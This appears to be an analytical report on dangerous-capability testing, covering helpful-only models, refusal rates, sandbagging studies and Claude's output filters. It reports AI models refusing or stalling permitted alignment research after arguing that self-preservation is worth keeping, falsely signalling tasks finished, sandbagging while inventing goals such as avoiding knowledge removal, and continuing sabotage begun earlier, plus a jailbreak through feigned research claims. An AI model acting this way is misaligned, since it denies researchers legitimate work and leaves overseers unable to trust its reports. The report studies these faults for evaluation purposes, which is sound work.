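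METR tested a pre-release snapshot on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some focused on research and development. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. The tasks METR had ready weren't enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability, but METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

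The most exam-like test of AI research was Anthropic's own set of automated tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. Mythos 5 passed the level set for skilled human work on every task except writing a compiler for a new programming language, where it scored 85.3% against a mark of 90%. Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks to show that a model is below the threshold, because recent models are too good at them.

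Anthropic says these tasks can generally run on the fully trained model without refusals. Mythos Preview checked 240 transcripts from the tasks for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and researchers reviewed anything suspicious. Anthropic reported no refusals. On a separate test of coding requests for AI safety research, Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model the company had tested. Because there were almost no refusals to remove, a helpful-only version could hardly have scored higher.

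Other problems changed the research scores substantially. Anthropic found that it had run the training-speed task on a mixture of processors, which affected the results. On fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's average speed-up rose from 42.42 times to 60.81 times (43%), and Mythos 5 reached 69.61. Opus 4.8 reached only 32.64, compared with 50.67 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It typically made one round of further improvements and stopped, although its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best. Checking the hardware and getting the model to keep working would have improved the estimate of research ability more than training away its refusals.

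The main disagreement about the research threshold doesn't involve refusals either. In June, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its work but was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold. METR's estimate came five months and several models later, so it doesn't show that the June judgment was wrong.

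## When the helpful-only model is itself an unreliable instrument

Anthropic and OpenAI both used helpful-only models for some of their biology tests. Those tests measure ability only if a model that no longer refuses also performs as well as it can.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined five helpful-only models. Three were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx, an open model, and a Qwen3.5 model with its refusals ablated.

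In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) made helpful-only versions of several popular open-weight models, because the big companies keep theirs for internal use. The 2026 study used the version based on Qwen3-32B. The original model refused 89% of a set of 100 harmful requests, and the Jinx version refused none. The Jinx version scored lower than the original on following instructions (70.0% versus 70.9%), graduate-level science (62.6% versus 66.9%), and mathematics (80.1% versus 87.1%). Zhao and Dong call these losses minor. An evaluator who checked only these numbers would probably have accepted Jinx as a good instrument.

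### What the five models did

| Helpful-only model | Main faults in the 2026 study |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional misaligned answers; agrees with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often refuses harmful requests; regrets complying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sometimes refuses; agrees with delusions; sandbags more than the safety-trained version |
| Jinx 32B | Often badly misaligned; regrets complying; agrees with delusions |
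| Ablated Qwen3.5 | Some misaligned answers; agrees with delusions |

The simplest fault in a helpful-only model is that it still refuses some requests. Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and from several other tests. Opus 4.5 refused less often. These refusals lower a danger score just as ordinary refusals do, but an evaluator can count them and correct for them.

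Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is harder to correct for because a sandbagged answer looks like an ordinary mistake. In one test, models received simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been assigned. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the safety-trained version, and wrote in its reasoning that the goal mattered more than accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their safety-trained versions, or less.

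This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 had a hidden agenda, since the researchers assigned the goal and the model, trained to do what it's told, prioritised it. The safety-trained version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, so its lower rate may partly reflect suspicion rather than honesty. A normal biology exam doesn't include a goal that conflicts with scoring well, but agentic tests sometimes give the model a role and a mission, and an evaluator could create such a conflict by accident.

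Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often disowned their harmful answers when the user asked about them afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the training was shallow. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. Their ability to refuse seems to have been broken, since simply following instructions would have led them to refuse.

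Four of the five helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests apparently also taught them not to question absurd statements.

The misaligned answers came from eight open-ended questions used to detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Jinx's answers included suggestions of dangerous or criminal actions, wishes for world domination, and sometimes invented instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Sonnet 4 produced much less of this. Its answers mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better, which is a natural result of training a model never to refuse. The researchers warn that such a preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

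Ablation can also replace a refusal with a bad answer. Qwen models learn to avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 gave the party's view on 72.5% of such questions and refused 21%. The ablated version stopped refusing, but gave the party's view on 96.5%. Counting only refusals would make the ablation look completely successful, even though the model was no more informative than before. A refusal rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out a similar problem with weapons questions, though the study doesn't show that one occurs.

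### Testing whether the anti-refusal training was to blame

Little is public about how helpful-only models are made, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used simple anti-refusal training, which rewards compliance with harmful requests, and added math problems to preserve general ability.

Most of the same faults appeared. Haiku and Qwen both gave some misaligned answers, generally more as training went on. Haiku seemed subtly misaligned, often expressing a wish for greater capabilities. The models expressed regret about complying, flattered users and ignored system prompts that told them to refuse. On the other hand, training the Qwen models entirely in English made them comply with harmful requests in Chinese too, and reduced their political censorship.

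Any fine-tuning might disturb a model, so the researchers ran controls in which they replaced the anti-refusal examples with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still refused most harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, which suggests that the anti-refusal examples caused the misalignment. Examples from some sources produced more of it than examples from others.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model more misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that scored 7% on a misalignment measure before any further training. Fine-tuning it on some harmless human-written datasets raised its score to as much as three times the original. OpenAI hadn't investigated whether the same happens in other models.

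The two results are compatible because the starting points differed. The 2026 controls began with safety-trained models, while OpenAI began with a model that was already slightly misaligned, so the extra training had existing misalignment to amplify. In malicious fine-tuning, if removing the refusals introduces a fault, later training in a harmful field could make that fault worse.

Using a snapshot from before refusal training may not avoid the problem, because the snapshot may refuse requests even though nobody deliberately taught it to. The researchers took open base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and trained them to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests. Adding anti-refusal training to a base model also often produced more misalignment than adding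 it to a safety-trained one.

### Training a character instead of just compliance

The researchers suspected that the simple training taught models to comply without giving them a consistent idea of what sort of assistant they were. They wrote a "constitution" describing a well-behaved helpful-only model, which answers political questions objectively and complies with harmful requests unless a system prompt tells it to refuse. They then trained models on questions about the constitution, and trained some versions on synthetic documents based on it as well.

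Training on the documents reduced misaligned answers, regret and political censorship, and made the models more likely to follow a system prompt that told them to refuse. Without such a prompt, they still complied with most harmful requests. The models became slightly more misaligned after answering harmful requests, but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers for misalignment found none that worked consistently.

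The models still often agreed with delusions, even though part of the training was meant to stop this. They also gave more misaligned answers when they couldn't reason first, and sometimes described themselves as safety-trained.

The helpful-only models trained on synthetic documents sandbagged on the arithmetic test significantly more often than either the safety-trained models or the other helpful-only models. They reasoned openly that doing the task would hinder their goal. Occasionally they did this without having been given a goal and made one up, such as getting deployed or avoiding having knowledge removed.

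Training on the synthetic documents gave the most consistent helpful-only character, and the resulting models very rarely expressed regret. But a dangerous-capability test needs a model that performs as well as it can, and these models did so less reliably than a model with cruder training. Training on the questions alone avoided the rise in sandbagging and still fixed many of the other faults, so it may be the better choice for testing.

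The researchers also checked whether their helpful-only Qwen models had strong negative reactions that didn't show in their answers. They measured internal activity associated with negative emotions such as guilt and desperation, and with positive ones such as calm. Activity linked to negative emotions was higher for harmful answers than for harmless ones, but generally lower than activity linked to positive emotions. This is mild evidence that the calm answers didn't hide reluctance, but it provides little evidence about larger models or about whether a model is performing as well as it can.

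### Hesitation during real dangerous-capability tests

All of these tests examined the model's character in artificial settings. For its Mythos 5 card, Anthropic also checked whether similar behaviour had occurred during some of its real dangerous-capability tests, none of which was critical to its decisions about risk. Claude Mythos Preview read 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate errors, half-hearted help, or reasoning about doing any of these. The transcripts included the 240 from AI research tasks already mentioned, 1,700 from the helpful-only version's tests on known biological weapons, and 500 from cyber tests. Researchers then read every transcript that scored above a low threshold.

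Nine did. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task but decided to make a proper effort. In two, its reasoning showed that, out of concern about harm, it meant to hold back on part of a task about evading the checks on DNA orders. The ninth was harmless because the model had only decided not to game a test of a program's speed.

In another published excerpt, the helpful-only model wrote "I keep going back and forth" about whether to refuse. It then answered, but warned that its solution wouldn't get past modern screening.

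Eight worrying transcripts out of 1,700, about one in 200, are too few to change an average much. But the clearest cases came from a single test, on evading DNA-order checks, where Mythos 5 succeeded for only two of ten targets. With so few targets, holding back on one more would change the result by ten percentage points. Anthropic isn't sure that the two answers were worse, because models make similar compromises just to complete the task.

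Anthropic acknowledges that this adds some uncertainty but thinks the effect was small. The hesitation didn't seem to cause refusals or materially worse work. This version also usually told users about weaknesses in its answers, so an expert red teamer would have noticed any reluctance and pushed past it. The company also relied heavily on harmless tasks, which shouldn't provoke these concerns. This last argument is the most convincing one for the decision about novel weapons. It gives less support to the automated scores on known weapons, which involved neither a harmless task nor an expert.

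Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of each version of Mythos 5 to look for misaligned behaviour. The helpful-only version mostly kept the original's very low rates of misaligned action. The biggest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how consistently its actions matched its stated views. It would say that an AI shouldn't cooperate with misuse, and then cooperate. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 were similarly inconsistent when they expressed regret for complying. But Mythos 5 showed nothing like the wish for world domination that Jinx expressed, so removing refusals doesn't inevitably cause that kind of damage.

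### What reading transcripts can miss

Anthropic had done a similar check for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, using 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts, and researchers read the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

Anthropic then looked for sandbagging that the model hadn't put into words. If a model starts hiding an ability partway through training, its scores on some tasks should fall between one snapshot and the next. Of around 200 tasks with enough data, eight showed a clear fall. Three were weapons-related tasks on which later safety-trained snapshots often refused, which is the problem helpful-only models are meant to solve, and the helpful-only version didn't refuse and scored highly. Two were AI research tasks that the models had nearly mastered, and one was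 a cyber task affected by a quirk in short sessions. The other two were weapons-related tasks with few refusals. Anthropic didn't fully understand why scores fell on them, but a quick look suggested harmless variation.

Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging could easily escape this kind of check if the model never mentions it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a reason to take that seriously. One team prepared models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones did. In the first phase, the second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but misclassified all but one of the models. The paper also suggests that training a model only against explicit refusals could teach it to underperform quietly instead. That is a hypothesis, but it fits the helpful-only Mythos 5, which kept some of its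 reservations after it had stopped refusing.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also guarded against a faulty helpful-only version by testing several snapshots, both helpful-only and safety-trained, and counting the scores that any of them achieved towards its final assessment. If one version holds back, it matters much less as long as another attempts the task to the best of its ability. Taking the highest of several noisy scores slightly overestimates capability, but in a safety test that is usually better than underestimating it.

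Comparing scores on dangerous tests with scores on similar harmless ones also helps. If a new model improves at fixing ordinary laboratory protocols but not at a related virology test, the evaluator should ask why. Mythos 5 passes this rough check, since both of its scores were slightly below Mythos Preview's.

### How the framing of a test changes the answer

In one of the Mythos 5 transcripts, the helpful-only model recognised that it was probably taking a biosecurity test and gave this as one reason for helping. If a model is still somewhat reluctant to help with harmful tasks, the description of a task can therefore affect whether it makes a full effort.

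In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) measured this effect in the safety-trained Qwen3-32B, the model from which Jinx was made. They picked 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to reason that it was being tested, and ran each 500 times. The model complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning described the test as one of ability, such as following complex instructions, but only 25.2% of the time when its reasoning described a test of its willingness to refuse.

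That comparison alone can't show that the framing caused the difference, so the researchers also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning. Ten of the eleven shifted compliance in the expected direction, and compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points between the main pair they compared. One passage in the paper reverses the effect of the inserted sentences, but the discussion supports this reading. Another open model, OLMo, showed a similar pattern.

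A helpful-only model refuses less often, so its scores should vary less with how a task is described. Two evaluators could still get different results from the same task and model version if one described the task as a test of skill and the other as a test of safety. Describing it as a test of skill may also make the model more cooperative than it would be in ordinary use, which is an advantage when measuring ability.

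### Why a low score proves less than a high one

In the invented example from the start of the report, the helpful-only version attempts all 1,000 hazardous questions and gets 600 right. Suppose instead that it refuses 100 of them and deliberately fails another 100. If it gets 60% of the remaining 800 right, it scores 48%. An evaluator who spots the refusals and leaves them out raises the estimate to 53%, but can't tell from the score that the deliberate failures are still lowering it by about 7 points.

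A helpful-only score can understate danger even when it is far higher than the public product's score, because the model may still have performed below its ability. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it didn't use it. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since underperforming can only lower a score.

In Anthropic's tests of harmful influence campaigns, the helpful-only Opus 5 fell well short, as described earlier, but the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive for two reasons unrelated to refusals: the test seemed too easy, and its targets were simulated people. How much the Opus 5 result proves depends on whether that version performed as well as it could. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Opus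 5's use inside the company, which is somewhat reassuring, but an influence campaign is a very different kind of task.

Agreeing with delusions could also lower a danger estimate by wasting participants' time. In an uplift trial, a participant may come up with a plan that can't work. A good assistant would point that out, but a model that agrees with delusions may go along with the plan. An attacker using the same model would have the same problem, so the trial's estimate would be accurate for that attacker but too low for someone with a better-made helpful-only model.

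### Whether it makes a better or worse researcher

The same habits would make a model a worse research assistant. Research colleagues are valuable largely because they point out flawed experiments and results that are too good to be true, and an assistant that supports delusions seems unlikely to do that. A lab might also want to reimpose some limits before giving a helpful-only model access to its code, but most of these models ignored instructions to refuse harmful requests.

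The study tested character rather than research skill, so we don't know how much research usefulness is lost when refusals are removed. Its results, like the small benchmark losses that often follow changes to a model's weights, are still a reason to doubt that usefulness stays exactly the same. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 suggests that a carefully made helpful-only model may have fewer of these faults, but the audit looked for misaligned behaviour and didn't measure research quality.

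However, a helpful-only model can attempt research that a safety-trained one might resist, such as training another model to have different values. Some safety work already depends on this kind of model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 to run and score its investigations of Mythos 5, and OpenAI used its helpful-only GPT-4o to study how misalignment spreads.

The two-factor formula shows when the exchange is worthwhile. If the helpful-only version attempts everything, it scores higher than the ordinary model only when:

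*share of accuracy lost < share of requests the ordinary model refuses*

In the invented research test, the ordinary model refuses 1% of requests, so the helpful-only version does worse if it loses more than 1% of the ordinary model's accuracy. Jinx lost about 8% of the original Qwen's accuracy in mathematics and 6% in science. On work that needed those skills, Jinx would score higher only if the original refused more than 6 to 8% of requests. Few ordinary research tasks provoke that many refusals, but some kinds of alignment research might.

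*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that models could cause harm by refusing to train other models in ways they disagree with, but that models which train others however they are asked could be just as harmful. A helpful-only model is designed to comply in this way. If it also expresses a wish for fewer restrictions, as the helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 sometimes did, it would be a poor choice to leave in charge of another model's training.

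## Claude models that refused alignment research

Two of Anthropic's leading models from late 2025 refused about 60% of the safety research tasks that a British government body gave them. Removing those refusals would have changed their scores on this kind of research a great deal. Most of the evidence so far, however, has supported the assumption that models attempt nearly every research task, so removing refusals hardly changes a research score.

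The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, set out to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. It published early results in November 2025 and a full account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the following April. The researchers found no sabotage, but refusals were common.

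### The tasks, and which models refused them

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in a simulated deployment inside the company. The researchers used Petri, an open-source auditing program, to have a second model write the user's messages and make up the output of every tool. To make the simulation convincing, they copied the real Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long sessions.

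Every task combined a safety goal or a general goal with a method. The safety goals included making a model less prone to unwarranted whistleblowing, weakening its drive to preserve itself, and changing its values or its view of a particular issue. The general goals included improving a model's mathematics and fixing its errors in using tools. Both kinds of task used the same methods, such as generating training data, summarising experiments, or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious traffic. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model, and whether it had a user to talk to.

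Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused the safety goals far more often than the general ones. Since the methods were the same, the purpose of the research must explain most of the difference. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. AISI later put the refusal rates on safety research at 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5, in a summary included in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

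### What the models objected to

The models often objected to the aim of the research. They wrote that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances and worth keeping, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it saw fit. In other cases they objected to the scale of the job. They were willing to offer recommendations but not to change production models or training data themselves, saying that people at Anthropic should approve and oversee such changes.

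The models also objected to taking part in their own training, but this objection probably explains few of the refusals. When Souly and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that the assistant was working on a different model, the overall refusal rate didn't change. The rewrite may not have removed the worry completely, since an assistant could still suspect that the other model would replace it. The reasons a model gives for refusing are therefore a poor guide to what would make it agree.

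Reasoning before answering made Opus 4.5 slightly more willing to do the tasks. It sometimes considered refusing, decided it was overthinking the wider implications, and then did the task. Sonnet 4.5 didn't show this pattern, and reasoning made little difference to its refusals.

The researchers encountered the same behaviour only twice in their own work. In a chat window, Sonnet 4.5 declined to reformat text describing the study's scenarios, to avoid assisting research involving deception or harmful capabilities. The other time, a researcher wanted Claude Code to edit transcripts automatically so that models being tested would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers justifying the project, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with that page.

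### Why alignment work looks like misuse

Much AI research, such as work on making training runs faster, looks innocuous, but alignment researchers often have to mention harm or deception because they study the behaviour they want to prevent. The sandbagging study in the previous section needed models that hid their abilities. People who test refusals need collections of harmful prompts, and people who train filters need examples of what the filter should catch. Researchers who study a model's values have to change them, which is also what someone would do to corrupt a model.

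Anthropic reproduced the refusals in its own test. In each case, a user described their background and project, then asked for help coding a piece of safety research. The company concluded that its models were reacting to wording common in jailbreaks, such as justifying a request in advance or explaining at length why it is legitimate. A researcher who gives plenty of context may therefore look more suspicious than one who just asks for the code.

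A small test from 2025 supports the same conclusion. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes asking four models to rewrite 100 harmful requests as safe ones of similar length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but some of its output was incomplete or poor, which a count of refusals would not show.

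Anthropic's most detailed example comes from Opus 4.6. A user wanted a program that would make safety tests look like ordinary use to the model being tested. This is a standard aim in the field, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The program was meant to make safety evaluations more reliable, but Opus 4.6 refused, arguing that it would undermine them and work against Anthropic's mission.

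Anthropic thought this odd argument might be a cover story, so it examined the model's internal activity. Patterns associated with harmful and deceptive requests appeared while the model was still reading the prompt. Anthropic found no additional sign of deceit where the model made its argument. The evidence comes from one transcript, which Anthropic calls representative, and suggests that the model had really mistaken the request for a harmful one.

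Misunderstanding can't fully explain the 4.5 models' refusals, because a model that defends self-preservation has understood the research and disagrees with it. Better wording can clear up a misunderstanding, but it may not change the model's position.

The suspicion also has some basis. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that testers could often get Opus 4.6 to write hateful posts for fake grassroots campaigns by saying they needed examples to train a hate-speech filter. Researchers do need such examples, and a model that accepted every claim to be doing research would be more useful to them, but it would also be more useful to people who lied about doing research.

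### Why 60% is not the rate for alignment research in general

AISI chose its safety goals partly because earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 suggested that these goals would provoke unusual behaviour. This is a good way to look for sabotage, but the resulting tasks don't represent all alignment research. Much of that work is debugging code, running experiments and making charts, and the study contains no evidence that models often refuse such tasks.

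The simulation may also have provoked some of the refusals. The model playing the user had instructions to convince the assistant that the task was against its interests, without making it refuse outright. Even with general goals, it sometimes made a harmless task sound worrying. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into one to train models to solve homework problems instead of teaching the student. When the researchers removed this pressure from the general tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused them less often, but Opus 4.5 refused them slightly more.

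Suspicion of being tested doesn't explain the refusals well. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 12.7%, yet the two models refused safety research about equally often.

The refusal rate also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Petri lets the simulating model rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which it often did after a refusal. If an assistant refuses twice and then agrees, its refusal rate on that task is 67% averaged over the attempts, 100% if any refusal counts, and 0% if only the last attempt counts.

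No Anthropic employee had reported such refusals getting in the way of their work with Claude Code, beyond an occasional small change to a prompt. Anthropic also found the refusals fairly easy to get around. A researcher can reword a refused request and lose only a few minutes, but on a benchmark with fixed prompts, the same refusal would score zero. The score on these tasks could therefore greatly understate how useful the model would be to a patient researcher.

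### Tasks submitted without being attempted

Rewording only works when somebody is there to do it, and in some of AISI's runs the assistant worked alone. It had a tool for signalling that it had finished, which Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 frequently used without attempting the task. An automated system that checked only for this signal would have counted the work as done.

The simulation then sent a standard message asking the model to continue. After two or three of these messages, the models occasionally reconsidered whether the task was harmful and went ahead. A fixed reminder can therefore recover some of the lost work, so two evaluators could get different research scores from the same model if their software handled an early finish differently.

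### Refusals in later models

Anthropic tried to reduce these refusals in Opus 4.6, and both its own test and AISI's show a large drop.

| Model | AISI's simulated tasks | Anthropic's coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 models | 60–62% | about 60% |
| Opus 4.6 | 26% | 14% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | worse than Opus 4.6, better than the 4.5 models |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | near zero | – |
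| Mythos 5 | – | lowest so far |

AISI had three working days to test an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, and found it more willing to accept a user's explanation and less suspicious of the user's motives. Opus 4.6 often said that it disapproved of the research but then completed the technical work, which is all that a research score counts. Its suspicion apparently declined faster than its disagreement. It still refused safety goals more often than general ones.

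Newer models didn't always refuse less. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 did substantially worse than the earlier Opus 4.6 on the same kind of request. Opus 4.1, the oldest Claude model AISI tested, refused less than the 4.5 models that followed it. These refusals evidently depend on how Anthropic trained each model and don't simply increase or decrease with capability.

UK AISI then expanded its tests to 297 scenarios, in which the model had to carry out a whole research task alone. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. None of the four started sabotaging research unprompted, but all except Opus 4.7 sometimes continued sabotage already begun in an earlier transcript.

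The scenarios had changed since the first study, so the fall from about 60% to near zero wasn't measured on the same test. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A model that recognises a test might cooperate more than it would in real use, and AISI can't rule that out.

Anthropic's own test supports the trend, since Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model. If the test hadn't changed since February, its refusal rate was below Opus 4.6's 14%. Fable 5, even with its extra filters, did only slightly worse than Mythos 5 and better than all the older models. The test used single requests for code, so its results are weaker evidence about long projects than AISI's scenarios are. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on the subject, although Anthropic still checks for uncooperative behaviour in its general audit.

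### What removing the refusals would have done to a research score

AISI's refusal rates fit directly into the two-factor formula. Suppose each model is right on half of the safety research tasks it attempts, as in the invented research test, and the tasks it refuses are no harder for it than the others.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Score with refusals | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
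| Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 19% | 50% |
| Opus 4.5 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | 74% | 37% | 50% |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | nearly 100% | nearly 50% | 50% |

Removing refusals would multiply Opus 4.5's score by 2.5, compared with a fivefold effect on the invented hazardous test and a 1% effect on the invented research test. It would raise Opus 4.6's score by about a third and barely change the scores of the two newest models.

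A helpful-only version may be less accurate than the ordinary model, as several cases in the previous sections showed. Even so, a helpful-only Opus 4.5 would score higher on these tasks than the ordinary model unless it lost more than 60% of its accuracy. For Opus 4.6, the limit would be 26%, and for Mythos Preview even a small loss would outweigh the gain from removing refusals. An evaluator would still have to check that the model no longer refused safety research, given how often the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 refused harmful prompts.

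The effect on a broad research benchmark would be much smaller. If one in ten tasks were the kind AISI used and Opus 4.5 attempted all the others, it would attempt 94% of the benchmark. Removing refusals would raise its score from 47% to 50%. An evaluator could easily miss a 3-point rise or attribute it to noise, even though the model was refusing most of the tasks closest to alignment. Reporting a separate refusal rate for safety research would make the problem immediately visible.

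Refusals could also produce a false trend. If the ordinary models were 50% accurate on the AISI tasks they attempted, their overall scores would rise from 20% for Opus 4.5 to nearly 50% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview would appear nearly two and a half times as good at alignment research, even though the models differed only in how often they refused. Testing both models without refusals would avoid this mistake.

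### Do misuse safeguards distort ordinary work?

Mistaking safety research for misuse could be one symptom of a wider problem. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, simeon_c (2026) argues that safeguards against misuse make models behave badly in ordinary work near a forbidden subject. A model has to become extremely suspicious to resist persistent, skilled attackers, and on this view the suspicion spreads to legitimate users. It may then show up as power-seeking or drastic action against the user, which would be much worse than a refusal.

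The post proposes removing most safeguards against hacking, including filters that cut an agent off. For biology, it would keep the filters but drop the refusals trained into the model. It bases both proposals on a single incident involving the author's cofounder, plus conjecture about the cause. simeon_c says such a decision needs experimental evidence and suggests several experiments. One would measure misaligned behaviour on tasks that come gradually closer to hacking. Another would compare models with different combinations of trained refusals and filters. The post reports no results from either.

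The refusals of safety research support a weaker version of the argument. In the Opus 4.6 example, the model treated a legitimate request as harmful, and Anthropic saw this in the model's internal activity as well as in its answer. But AISI also looked for sabotage, which is more serious, and found none by the models that refused most of its safety research. Those tasks weren't about hacking, where simeon_c expects the worst effects.

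Anthropic's results also suggest that a developer can reduce refusals of safety research while the model continues to refuse malicious requests. In Anthropic's test, refusals of safety research fell from about 60% for Opus 4.5 to 14% for Opus 4.6. On a set of 150 malicious coding requests, Opus 4.5 refused 100% and Opus 4.6 refused 99.3%.

A test closer to hacking found some sign of a trade-off between safety and usefulness. It gave Claude Code a mix of malicious prompts and legitimate but sensitive security work. Sonnet 4.5 refused 63% of the malicious prompts and succeeded on 97% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 4.6 refused 83% and succeeded on 92%. When Anthropic added its standard safety instructions and a reminder to check files for malicious content, Opus 4.6 improved to 99.6% and 96%, which a strict trade-off wouldn't allow. The test measured only refusals and successful help, so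 it can't show whether safeguards cause the misaligned behaviour that simeon_c describes.

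## Claude Fable 5: filters that also block research

By June 2026, Claude models had almost stopped refusing safety research, but that month Anthropic released a product with filters outside the model that also block legitimate research. It released the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else, and only Fable 5 has these filters. Because the weights are identical, any gap between the two products' scores must come from the filters or from chance. A comparison with a helpful-only version is less clean because its weights differ.

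### What happens when a filter triggers

Anthropic first released Mythos 5, with the cyber filter lifted, to Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. It planned a second program for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filter lifted but the cyber filter still on. The name "Mythos 5" therefore covers more than one configuration. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later went offline because of US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return on July 1, with an extra classifier against the jailbreak that had prompted the controls.

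Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival), and frontier AI development. Anthropic also kept an older filter that blocks a narrow set of requests related to biological and chemical weapons.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent Opus model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic explains that its API, the interface for software, instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Programmers have to set up any fallback themselves.

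The same weights can therefore get three different scores on one cyber test. With the filter off, the score is the model's own. With fallback, it is close to Opus 4.8's, because Opus handles most of the requests. With flagged requests blocked and no fallback, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's cyber tests.

Filters can lower scores on tests unrelated to weapons or hacking. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, Anthropic notes that Fable 5 scored zero wherever a filter intervened on two benchmarks, one for desktop computer use and one for business workflows. Anthropic says these interventions probably lowered the model's published scores.

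At launch, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. Most people never triggered a filter, while a biologist would have triggered one on most questions.

After a filter is triggered, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an Anthropic help page for Fable 5 and its successors. The filters also check files, search results and saved memories, so a paper that the model reads could trigger one. Suppose a project takes 50 requests, each with a 1% chance of triggering a filter. If the user never switches back, Opus will answer about 22% of the requests on average.

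### Hidden limits on AI development

The AI development filter caused the most anger, although it affected the fewest requests. Anthropic worried that Claude could speed up other companies' work on systems as risky as Anthropic's, possibly without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a filter would also stop people who ignored the terms.

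The policy fits Anthropic's wider position on the pace of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an essay in which the company argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic wouldn't pause alone, because that would let less cautious developers catch up.

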